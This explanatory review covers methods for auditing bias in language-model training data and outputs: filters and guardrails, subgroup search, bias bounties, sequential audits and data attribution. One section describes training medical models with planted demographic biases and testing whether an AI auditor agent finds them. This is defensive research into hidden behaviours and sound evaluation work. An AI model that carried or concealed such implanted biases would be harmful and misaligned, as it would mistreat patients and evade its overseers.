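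The study also found that filters meant to keep only English text removed pages from Asian sites more often. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, but the filters also mistook English text full of foreign names for another language. Asian sites still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for topic and length. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy. For most filters, they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages instead of using developers' actual cut-offs. The removal rates therefore show which sites are most at risk but do not measure how much a particular company discarded.

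### Four filters and three guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues published *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit of both pretraining filters and guardrails. A guardrail is a separate model that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. The researchers collected sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin from 102,727 web documents. The table covers only the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged as harmful, and shows the share of them that each system flagged.

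| | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: blocklist used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Filter: Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Filter: Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Filter: HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Guardrail: Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| Guardrail: MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
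| Guardrail: Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The researchers conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. The guardrails' figures fit this conclusion, but among the filters, only C4's blocklist flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people.

A larger problem is that the table includes only flagged sentences, so it can't show which group loses more text overall. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. Filters flag 1,000 sentences about A, 500 of them because of a blocklist, and 200 about B, 150 of them because of the blocklist. The blocklist accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about A and 75% of those about B, but it flagged 5% of all sentences about A and only 1.5% of those about B.

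The samples contained 47,031 sentences for the comparison of transgender and cisgender people, 70,925 for gender and 9,975 for regions. The paper doesn't break these totals down by group, beyond reporting that each of the ten regions it analysed had at least 50 sentences. The most extreme result was for Central America, where C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates that high could mean many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as pornographic advertisements.

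Two people then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. For example, both a filter and a guardrail had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The annotators, a man and a woman, were linguistics undergraduates interning with the research team. The paper does not report whether either was transgender or which region they came from.

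The 88.5% is not the share of all filter removals that are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be borderline. The annotators also judged single sentences, whereas a filter often removes whole documents. The annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both usually chose to keep a sentence, they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, and their kappa was only 0.46. Opinion was most clearly divided over sexual advertisements, with some comments in favor of removing them because they treat women as objects and others in favor of keeping them so that sex workers remain visible.

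### How filtering changes models

An audit of a corpus can't show whether missing text causes errors. To test this, Welbl and colleagues trained language models from scratch on filtered versions of C4. Each version excluded documents that Perspective, the public toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents.

Even the model trained on all of C4 was worse at predicting AAL tweets than tweets in white-aligned English, with an average loss per token of 5.53 compared with 4.77. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 250 and 120, meaning the model was roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among that many equally likely options. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for AAL. It also created a gap between texts about female and male actors, which the original model had predicted equally well.

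The strictest filter removed so much data that the loss of variety may have caused some of the damage. Training a model on an equally small random sample of C4 would show how much. Filtering also reduced toxic output. Human raters judged 11% of the original model's continuations of AAL tweets toxic, compared with 2% of the most strictly filtered model's, though there were only 100 samples for each model and dialect.

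Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reported a similar side effect in GPT-2, a 2019 model that they altered after its training. They compared harmless AAL tweets with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. All the methods that change the model's word predictions raised perplexity more for AAL. At one method's most aggressive setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high for AAL as for white-aligned English, up from about three times as high before the model was altered. Crowdworkers also found that the altered models continued AAL tweets less well and often went off topic.

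Only one of their four methods, further training on non-toxic comments, resembles data filtering. The others steer or select the model's output. But all four depend on comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Xu and colleagues blame those labels, because annotators often misjudge AAL. If they are right, better labels would help whether developers filter the data or the output.

Later experiments, which didn't measure dialect, suggest that developers may need less filtering than they thought. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models on differently selected data. Removing toxic text made models less likely to produce it but worse at general tasks. Removing low-quality text made them better at most tasks but more likely to produce toxic text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a large enough model, trained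 for long enough, predicted text better after learning from an unfiltered pool than from any filtered version of it. If this holds for the largest models, keeping more AAL may reduce overall performance only slightly, but developers would still have to decide how much abusive text to keep.

Restoring the missing text would probably not be enough. *The Dialect Tax* (August 2026) compared texts with the same meaning in standard American English and other English dialects, and found unequal treatment at every stage it examined, including splitting text into tokens, pretraining, later training and answering questions. Splitting the text into single characters keeps unusual spellings from breaking into odd fragments, but it did not close the gap in accuracy.

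### Datasheets and data statements

Researchers have proposed standard forms so that each new user of a data set doesn't have to repeat the audit. A datasheet explains why and how the data were collected, what they contain, how they were labelled or cleaned, and what they are suitable for. A data statement does this for language data and also describes the language variety, the speakers and the annotators. Dodge and colleagues note that much of this is impossible to document for web text because its authors are unknown. They recommend recording the text's sources, its contents and what the filters removed.

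Developers often leave such records incomplete. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known language models or model families and describe how their developers chose the data. The training data was fully public for only two and not public at all for seven. Developers who described their filters rarely explained why they chose them or what effect the filters had. Records are more complete for popular data sets. In *Navigating Dataset Documentation in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 data set descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. All the recommended sections were complete for 86% of the 100 most downloaded data sets, but for only 8% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on risks and limitations, where a warning about a missing group would belong, made up 2% of the text.

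Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working with a deliberately flawed data set. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often. The experiment measured what the engineers said but did not test whether their models made fewer errors on any group. Testing this would require giving datasheets to some teams at random and comparing the errors of the systems built with and without them.

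Documentation may also have little effect on which data developers use. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 made without the blocklist, along with evidence of what the blocklist removed. Longpre and colleagues used such a version in their experiments. But when Deas and colleagues listed example models for each corpus in 2025, they listed none for the version without the blocklist.

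## Searching for groups nobody thought to check

An auditor who counts people or compares error rates has to start with a list of groups, and an error that affects only a group missing from the list goes unnoticed. Even a list that includes both sexes and every ethnicity can miss a large disparity. In this invented example, a model is tested on equal numbers of Black and white women and men:

| Error rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
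|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| White | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Both ethnicities | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model can have a 10% error rate for each sex and each ethnicity, yet err nine times as often on Black women and white men as on Black men and white women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though the disparity in a model can also arise by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a follow-up study by Kearns's team, in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each characteristic separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

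Adding the four intersections to the list would expose the disparity in the table, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. An auditor who defines groups by requiring, excluding or ignoring each of 18 yes-or-no characteristics can form about 387 million of them. The auditor also can't demand equal error rates for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model has a 100% error rate on the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from people's recorded characteristics.

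### Finding the worst group

The audit then becomes a search for the group g with the highest score:

score of g = share of people in g × (error rate in g − overall error rate)

Black women make up 25% of the people in the table and have an error rate eight points above average, so their score is 0.25 × 8 = 2 points. Kearns and colleagues apply the formula to false positive rates or approval rates instead of overall error rates, and they count gaps in either direction. For false positives, the share counts only group members who are actual negatives.

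The formula gives small groups little weight. A group with 10% of the people and an error rate 5 points above average scores 0.5, while a group with 1% and an error rate 30 points above average scores only 0.3. This protects against false alarms from tiny groups. But an auditor who tolerates scores up to 0.5 would pass a model whose error rate for 1% of people was 50 points above average.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. Doubling the number of characteristics squares the number of combinations, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. The number of cases needed to estimate every combination's score only about doubles.

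A cleverer search can't always avoid this. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but approves one group more often. An auditor who guesses "approved" for members of that group and "refused" for everyone else will be right more than half the time. Conversely, a simple rule that guesses the decisions correctly more than half the time picks out a group that the model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the group is essentially as hard as finding such a rule. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no program can find one quickly for every data set.

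Ordinary learning methods often solve such problems well enough in practice. An auditor can train a second model to predict the first model's errors from people's characteristics, then measure how well the first model performs on the people with the most predicted errors. This requires only each person's characteristics, the right answer and the first model's decision, so an outsider can do it without knowing what other data a company uses.

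Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 American communities. One program predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. A second used linear regression on 18 characteristics, such as ethnic makeup and the incomes of different ethnic groups, to look for sets of communities with unusual false positive rates. The first program then adjusted its predictions to reduce the gap, and the two repeated this thousands of times. As the researchers reduced the gap they allowed, the worst score fell from 2.5 points to zero, but the error rate rose from about 12% to about 21%. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

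A worst score of zero means the regression found no gap, though one may still have existed. The researchers also searched the same records they had used for training, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate and doesn't show whether the gaps would appear in new data.

### Clustering errors without group labels

When a collection has no group labels, an auditor can instead look for similar cases that the model often gets wrong:

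1. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar lists.
2. A program forms clusters of cases that have similar embeddings and similar errors.
3. A person or a language model describes what the cases in a high-error cluster have in common, such as "women in headscarves, photographed outdoors".
4. A person collects new cases that fit the description, and others that don't, and compares the error rates.

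The last step guards against false alarms from picking the worst of many groups. If a model's errors fall at random on 10% of 10,000 cases, the worst of 100 equal clusters formed by content alone will typically have an error rate of about 18%. If the program also uses the errors to form the clusters, as in step 2, the worst cluster will have an even higher error rate.

A cluster with a real problem may contain blurred pictures or difficult questions instead of a demographic group. The method can also miss a group if the embedding doesn't distinguish its members from other people. A cluster's description helps only someone who understands what it implies. For example, "X-rays with a chest drain" would not alert a person without medical knowledge.

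Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, tested a related search that uses embeddings but skips the clustering. They used it to audit a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing or drug use, from clinical notes. People had already annotated 81 notes for 28 categories of fact, which gave 2,268 answers to compare. The model's answers matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. The search program was not given the categories. It used the embeddings to predict where errors were likely, checked a case there, updated its predictions and repeated.

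The program chose cases most often from the least accurate categories (the rank correlation between accuracy and selection frequency was −0.84, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Embeddings can therefore lead a search to real weaknesses. But these categories were kinds of fact, not groups of patients, and embeddings may separate questions about housing from questions about drug use more easily than they separate patients by ethnicity.

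People's judgement of what a program shows them can also be unreliable. In *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025) asked students and colleagues whether two sets of coloured dots on an unlabelled chart looked different. The answers depended partly on the wording of the question. This is weak evidence about error clusters, because the charts were artificial, the researchers had chosen the groups in advance, and the dots did not represent a model's mistakes.

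### A bounty for better predictions

A high error rate for a group doesn't show that a model could do better, since any program will struggle to recognise faces that are mostly covered, for example. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) therefore asks people who report a group to prove that improvement is possible. Each submission contains a rule g that determines who is in the group and a model h that makes better predictions for those people. Anyone may submit any group, so people don't have to agree on a list beforehand.

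The organiser tests both parts on held-out data, meaning cases that nobody used for training, and calculates

gain = share of people in g × (current model's error rate in g − h's error rate in g)

If the gain is large enough, the updated system uses h for everyone in g and the old model for everyone else. Suppose g contains 10% of people, and h cuts their error rate from 30% to 20%. The overall error rate then falls by one percentage point. The process must also end. If the system starts with an overall error rate of 28% and every accepted submission removes at least one point, it can be updated at most 28 times.

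A later update can harm an earlier group that overlaps with the new one. For example, a model for people over 60 might be worse for older Black women than the model submitted earlier for Black women. The algorithm checks for this and returns the earlier group's members to a previous version if it worked better for them. This avoids the trade-off in the crime experiment, where reducing the gaps raised the overall error rate, because the aim here is to make predictions as good as possible for each group rather than to equalize error rates.

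The protection covers only groups that someone has already submitted. When the researchers tested the algorithm on Oregon income data, updates for young and middle-aged people considerably raised the error rate for a mainly Native American group that they had not yet submitted.

### False alarms and the student trial

People who can submit thousands of groups may eventually find one that improves results on the held-out data only by luck. Globus-Harris and colleagues limit this risk by telling participants only whether the organiser accepted a submission, and they prove that wrong decisions are then unlikely if there are enough held-out cases. Their formula requires about 690 million cases to judge 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence when a gain of one percentage point matters. This is a worst-case figure, and they mention a refinement that would reduce it to about a tenth, but few organisations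 have even that many labelled cases. The held-out sets in their own experiments had between about 4,400 and 39,000 records.

In 2022, the researchers tried a simpler version with 83 students in 36 teams, using census data. The table shows six of the 15 updates by one of the most successful teams.

| Group submitted | Share of people | Group's error before | Group's error after | Overall error after |
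|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 5.3% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |
| People over 30 working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Estate agents | 0.8% | 31.5% | 29.1% | 16.8% |
| Cases chosen by a classifier trained on the errors | 0.1% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 16.7% |

The first two updates produced almost all of the improvement. They helped men and women about equally, so they are mainly evidence that the original model was poor, not that it was unfair to either sex. An auditor would be more likely to overlook the later groups, but their gains are also more likely to be due to chance. To save time, the organisers left out the safeguard and showed students the held-out error rate even for rejected submissions, so the trial does not provide a reliable false alarm rate.

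In one class, teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches reduced errors more than teams that relied on algorithms alone. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that people contribute something that software misses. In a separate experiment on data from 13 states, the researchers let a program find the groups by itself. It usually stopped after two to five rounds, and the groups it found were hard to describe. Error rates for 11 familiar demographic groups were on average 1.8 points higher with the program than when the researchers submitted those 11 groups one after another.

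The algorithm can't find an error that doesn't show up in the held-out data. If those data include too few members of a group, or only its easiest cases, the model may appear to serve the group well. And if the records lack the information that would predict a group's outcomes, nobody can submit a better model. The estate agents' error rate was still 29.1% after the update, which may mean that someone needs to collect different facts about them. In Twitter's bounty, people judged written submissions, so they could consider harms that no error rate measures.

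Whoever runs a bounty also decides which submissions count. According to research on the needs of queer people, summarised in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), companies have a conflict of interest when they run their own bounties, and communities should own them. Automatic updates would make it harder for a company to ignore a valid submission, but the company would still choose the held-out data.

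### Audits that can stop at any time

Checking an AI system's answers can require an expert, so auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the last. This makes ordinary statistics misleading. An auditor who recalculates a p-value after every case and can continue indefinitely will eventually get one below 0.05, even if the system has no fault.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a system should be right at least 80% of the time in every group, and the auditor suspects that it is right only 60% of the time in one of them. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and checks cases from that group. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. If the system is in fact right 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

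0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, no matter when the auditor stops or switches to a different group. Six wrong answers in ten cases would be enough, because 2⁶ × 0.75⁴ is about 20.3.

The system can also pass the audit. After checking a number of cases fixed in advance, the auditor starts a second series of bets, this time that the system does well even on the cases the auditor considers most suspicious.

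The researchers tested the method on a simulated system with an artificial weakness in chemistry questions. Searches that adapted to each answer found the weakness much more often than searches planned in advance, which frequently passed the faulty system. An auditor who already knew the location of the weakness needed only about 15 to 25 cases. In 100 simulated audits of a system with no weakness, none of the methods falsely reported one.

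The 5% guarantee covers only the claim that a failing group exists. It doesn't identify that group exactly or show that its members share a demographic characteristic. In these experiments, the method also ignored any group smaller than 5% of cases. Because it compares each group with a fixed target, it can miss a disparity between groups that both meet the target. With a target of 80%, it would accept a system that was right for 82% of one group and 99% of another. A pass is also weak evidence if the search was poor, as the failures of the fixed plans show.

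### Faces in poor light

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two neural networks to classify faces as female or male and tested them on three public collections. Their audit searches for groups defined first by demographic characteristics, then by conditions such as lighting, blur and glasses, and finally by combinations of the two. The table gives one network's accuracy.

| Collection | All photographs | Worst single condition | Worst combination |
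|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright lighting) | 65.9% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blur) | 91.4% |

In the first two collections, the worst combination was much worse than any single condition. The result for CelebA was the opposite, which shows that the search missed something. If the network was right on 89.3% of blurred photographs, its accuracy must have been that low or lower for some group of people in them. The search must have left that group out, either because it ignores combinations with too few photographs or because blur was not among the conditions it combined.

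The researchers report no false alarm rate, significance tests or minimum group size. The lowest UTKFace accuracy, 65.91%, matches 29 correct answers out of 44. If the group was that small, the margin of error is about 14 points. A network that was right 92.3% of the time would almost never make 15 mistakes in 44 cases, so the weakness is probably real. But picking the worst of many groups tends to make the weakness look larger than it is.

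Aslam and colleagues then retrained the networks in six ways and repeated the audit with the same groups. No method was best for every network and collection. On UTKFace, the method that most reduced the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy cut it from 26.4 to 16.7 points, partly because overall accuracy fell to 89.4%. Another method left a gap of 18.5 points but was more accurate overall (92.7%) and for the worst group (74.2%).

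### AI agents as bias auditors

An AI agent can question a model, form a theory about its errors and test it with further questions. To measure how well this works, researchers can plant a bias in a model and see whether the agent finds it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young people, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. They kept 163 versions that reliably showed their bias when a question mentioned the relevant group.

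The auditor was another language model, Gemma-4-31B. It first received ten of the biased model's answers that showed the bias, then had up to 15 turns to investigate. A third model scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor identified the racial bias best and the age bias worst. It tended to do better when the biased model mentioned the patient's group more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

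The researchers also gave the auditor three tools for examining the model's internal activity. All three helped it find the racial bias, but one, which pushes a model towards honest answers, lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 points.

These results don't show that an agent would discover a bias nobody suspected, because the ten examples had already revealed where to look. The main results also include no false alarm rate, and all 163 models had a planted bias, so an agent that reported some bias in every model would not have been penalised. A stricter test would mix in unbiased models, withhold the examples and count how often the agent reported a bias that wasn't there.

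A planted bias may also be easier or harder to find than one that a model picks up from ordinary data. Wang and colleagues found that how they trained a model affected how much evidence of the bias appeared in its reasoning and internal activity. Among models with the racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more of this evidence. An agent's score on models with planted biases is therefore not a reliable estimate of its chance of finding a real one. The researchers chose the auditor partly for its low cost, so a stronger model might do better.

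## Tracing errors back to training examples

After finding a group on which a model performs badly, an auditor needs to find out which training examples caused the errors. Counting and reading the data can reveal possible causes, such as mislabelled photographs, but can't show that they contributed to the errors. To show that, the auditor has to determine how the group's error rate would have changed if those examples had been absent from training.

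The most direct way to test whether particular training examples cause an error is to delete them, retrain the model and compare the error rates. Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, so a careful auditor trains several with the examples and several without. This is practical for one suspected source, such as a single website, but not for checking every example individually. If a model learns from 50,000 images and takes an hour to train, retraining it once without each image would take almost six years. Data attribution methods estimate the effects of such removals with far less computing.

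### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics. They calculate how the model would change if one training example counted very slightly less, then assume that removing the example altogether has a proportionally larger effect. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated effect of the removal is

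change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × gradient of test loss × inverse Hessian × gradient of training loss

It is easiest to read the last three parts from right to left:

1. The gradient of the training loss shows which way the example pulled each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and how hard. An example that the model already fits well has a gradient near zero.
2. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into the shift in the parameters that would follow the removal. The Hessian describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the model in place and the parameters hardly move.
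3. The gradient of the test loss converts that shift into a change in the loss on one test case.

A negative result means that the model would do better on the test case without the training example.

For instance, suppose a model predicts the same recovery time for every patient. It is trained on eight patients from group A, who needed 2 days, and two from group B, who needed 12. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 4 days. The model is tested on a new patient from B who needs 12 days. The gradient of the training loss for a patient from A is 4 − 2 = 2, the gradient of the test loss is 4 − 12 = −8, and the Hessian is 1. Removing one patient from A is therefore estimated to change the test loss by (1/10) × (−8) × 1 × 2 = −1.6. Retraining on the other nine patients gives a prediction of 4.22 days and changes the test loss by −1.75.

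The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. They approximate its effect on the test gradient once, then reuse the result for every training example. They checked the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misread digit, the estimates closely matched the changes they measured after removing each image and retraining the model.

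The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Both assumptions hold for that simple classifier but seldom for neural networks. Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be useful for a small neural network, though this is no longer mathematically guaranteed.

### Harm to a whole group

To rank training examples by their harm to a group, an auditor adds up each example's influence on all of the group's test cases. The examples with the most negative totals do the most harm. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the group members' gradients together before computing influence, so ranking the data for a whole group takes little more work than ranking it for one person.

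It is safer to add up all of the group's cases than only those the model got wrong, because removing an example might correct those cases but cause errors in others. Either way, the ranking is based on loss rather than errors. If removing an example raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40% in a yes-or-no decision, the loss falls a lot, but the decision is still wrong.

Yang and colleagues use the totals to give less weight to examples that harm the disadvantaged group more than the other group, then retrain the model. They tested two versions of this method on seven data sets with four measures of disparity, one of which compares approval rates rather than errors. Of the 28 combinations of data set and measure, the disparity fell by more than half in 17 with one version and in 19 with the other.

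### Learning from many retrainings

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, retrained models on a large scale but made each retraining provide information about every example. They trained each model on a random half of the data and recorded its score on a test case, meaning how strongly it preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. They then fitted a simple formula to the results:

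predicted score = constant + sum of the weights of the training examples included

An example's weight is how much its presence in the training data raises or lowers the score. If models trained with a certain photograph score 1.9 on average and otherwise similar models trained without it score 2.0, the photograph's weight is about −0.1. The same retrained models can be used for every test case.

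The researchers trained 300,000 models on halves of CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000 small pictures. Each model took 17 seconds to train on one processor, so a machine with eight processors could finish in about a week. The formula's predictions for new random halves correlated with the actual average scores at more than 0.99. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures made the model's answer wrong. Mislabelling 35 could have the same effect.

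Nobody can retrain a large language model 300,000 times. A later method called TRAK estimates similar weights from the gradients of far fewer models.

### Removing the most harmful examples

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used TRAK to decide which examples to delete. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how each training example affects each case in a separate validation set.
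2. Average these effects within each group.
3. Combine the group averages into one score per example, giving more weight to groups with higher losses.
4. Remove every example with a negative score and retrain.

They tested it on four tasks in which a spurious cue correlates with the right answer. In one, the model judges whether celebrities are young or old, and the training photographs contain too many young women and old men. In another, it recognises blond hair, and 94% of the people labelled blond are women. The other two use photographs of birds against land or water, and sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are the cue. The table shows accuracy for the group that the model classifies least accurately.

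| Task | Ordinary training | Harmful examples removed | The same, without any group labels | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| Blond hair | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Birds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 67.8% |

On the age task, removing the examples ranked most harmful raised worst-group accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This comparison is needed because any change to the training data can alter the result. The method also required removing only about 10,000 photographs, while equalising the groups required removing 30,000.

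Balancing requires a group label for every training example, while the main version of Jain and colleagues' method requires group labels only for the validation set. Another version uses no group labels. It sorts the validation cases by which training examples they depend on and treats cases with an unusual pattern as a group, so it could help an auditor who doesn't know which groups to check.

The worst-scoring categories of photographs included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of the photographs were mislabelled. Jain and colleagues deleted the five worst categories, which raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. Removing individual photographs raised it more, but a person can understand and check a rule about categories more easily than a list of 10,000 images.

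The researchers chose tasks with strong, known cues, so these gains may be larger than an auditor would see elsewhere. Attribution also can rank only examples already in the training set. If a group's errors come from too few examples or uninformative features (variance or noise, in Chen and colleagues' terms), there may be no harmful examples to remove.

### When many documents teach the same thing

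Web text is often repetitive, which makes it hard to trace a language model's errors to individual training examples. If a model learns the same insult from 50 pages, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, so each page has an influence close to zero even though together they are the whole cause.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects attribution. They trained a language model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function returns, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, the share was about 90% for TRAK and 70% for EK-FAC, a version of influence functions for large models. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it fell to less than 10% for TRAK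 and 45% for EK-FAC.

The methods failed partly because of how they calculate gradients. The usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore keeps only 1% of its gradient, even if the model learns the fact from that token. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens instead of all its tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share of those documents that a simple gradient method found rose from 1% to 100%.

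They also tested the new loss on a separate collection of real facts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 40%, compared with 8% under the old scoring. So some of the weakness of attribution is fixable. But an ordinary keyword search also found the invented facts well, because their names were distinctive, so an auditor should try one before a more elaborate method.

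A related problem arises when an auditor adds up scores to estimate the effect of removing many examples at once. In the recovery-time example, the estimates for removing four patients from A add up to −6.4, but the actual change is −9.8. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that removing a group can move the parameters too far for an estimate based on tiny changes to be accurate.

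Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, subtract a penalty for examples that push a model in the same direction. They retrained a small language model on many different subsets of its data and compared the results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.12 for TRAK, 0.17 for TracIn, another gradient method, and 0.36 for their own method. Their method did clearly better, but it would still often put two subsets in the wrong order.

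### Plausible sources and actual causes

An auditor who finds a prejudiced document at the top of a ranking has reason to keep looking, because the model might have made the same error without it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Wikipedia and found facts that it could state correctly, such as which country Paris is in. They then deleted the sentences that named both parts of each fact, along with many that named only one, and trained the model again. It had got about 660 of the facts right before the deletion, and it still got about 400 of them right afterward. The obvious sources were often unnecessary, although the search may have missed some sentences and a model can also infer a fact from related ones.

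For the facts that did disappear, the researchers tested whether attribution methods could find the deleted sentences. At most 26% of the top ten results named both parts of the fact, or 35% for a model trained on another collection. Results for grammar varied more. The methods did best on sentences like "there are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten results contained the same construction. For words such as "himself", the figure was 30%, while a keyword search found them every time.

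Many of the other results were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The study did not cover dialects, but someone tracing errors on African American Language (AAL) might also find both direct and indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misplaced attribution could lead to "unwarranted blame" or the removal of harmless data.

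*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) separated plausible sources from causes in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model had learned from 5,000 artificial tasks, and the researchers knew which contained misleading shortcuts. Removing the 5% of tasks that influence functions ranked most important lowered the model's average AUC by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for random removal. The random result varied by about 0.004 between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

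They then looked for the tasks that led the model to use shortcuts. TracIn's top results contained 1.81 times as many shortcut tasks as a random selection would, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest changed the model's behaviour more than removing those TracIn ranked highest, so influence functions were better at finding the tasks that mattered.

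### Interventions on language models

Deleting whole documents can be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a small language model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and odd words in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning particular words in context, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level with little loss of fluency.

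A more precise method might spare some of the harmless AAL text that toxicity filters remove, but the new model would have to be tested on AAL to find out. Matlin and colleagues recommend checking every change to the data for side effects on the model's other abilities. They also note that a successful change doesn't prove that the reason for trying it was right.

Cleaning training data does not always make a model less biased. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports that an automatic process reduced stereotypes in a collection of texts, but models trained further on the cleaned texts did not reliably become less biased. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

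To examine the effect of wrong labels, an auditor can ask whether the model would have decided differently about a person if a few training labels had been different. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) searches for sets of labels that would change a decision, and reports that this search was faster and more effective than influence functions.

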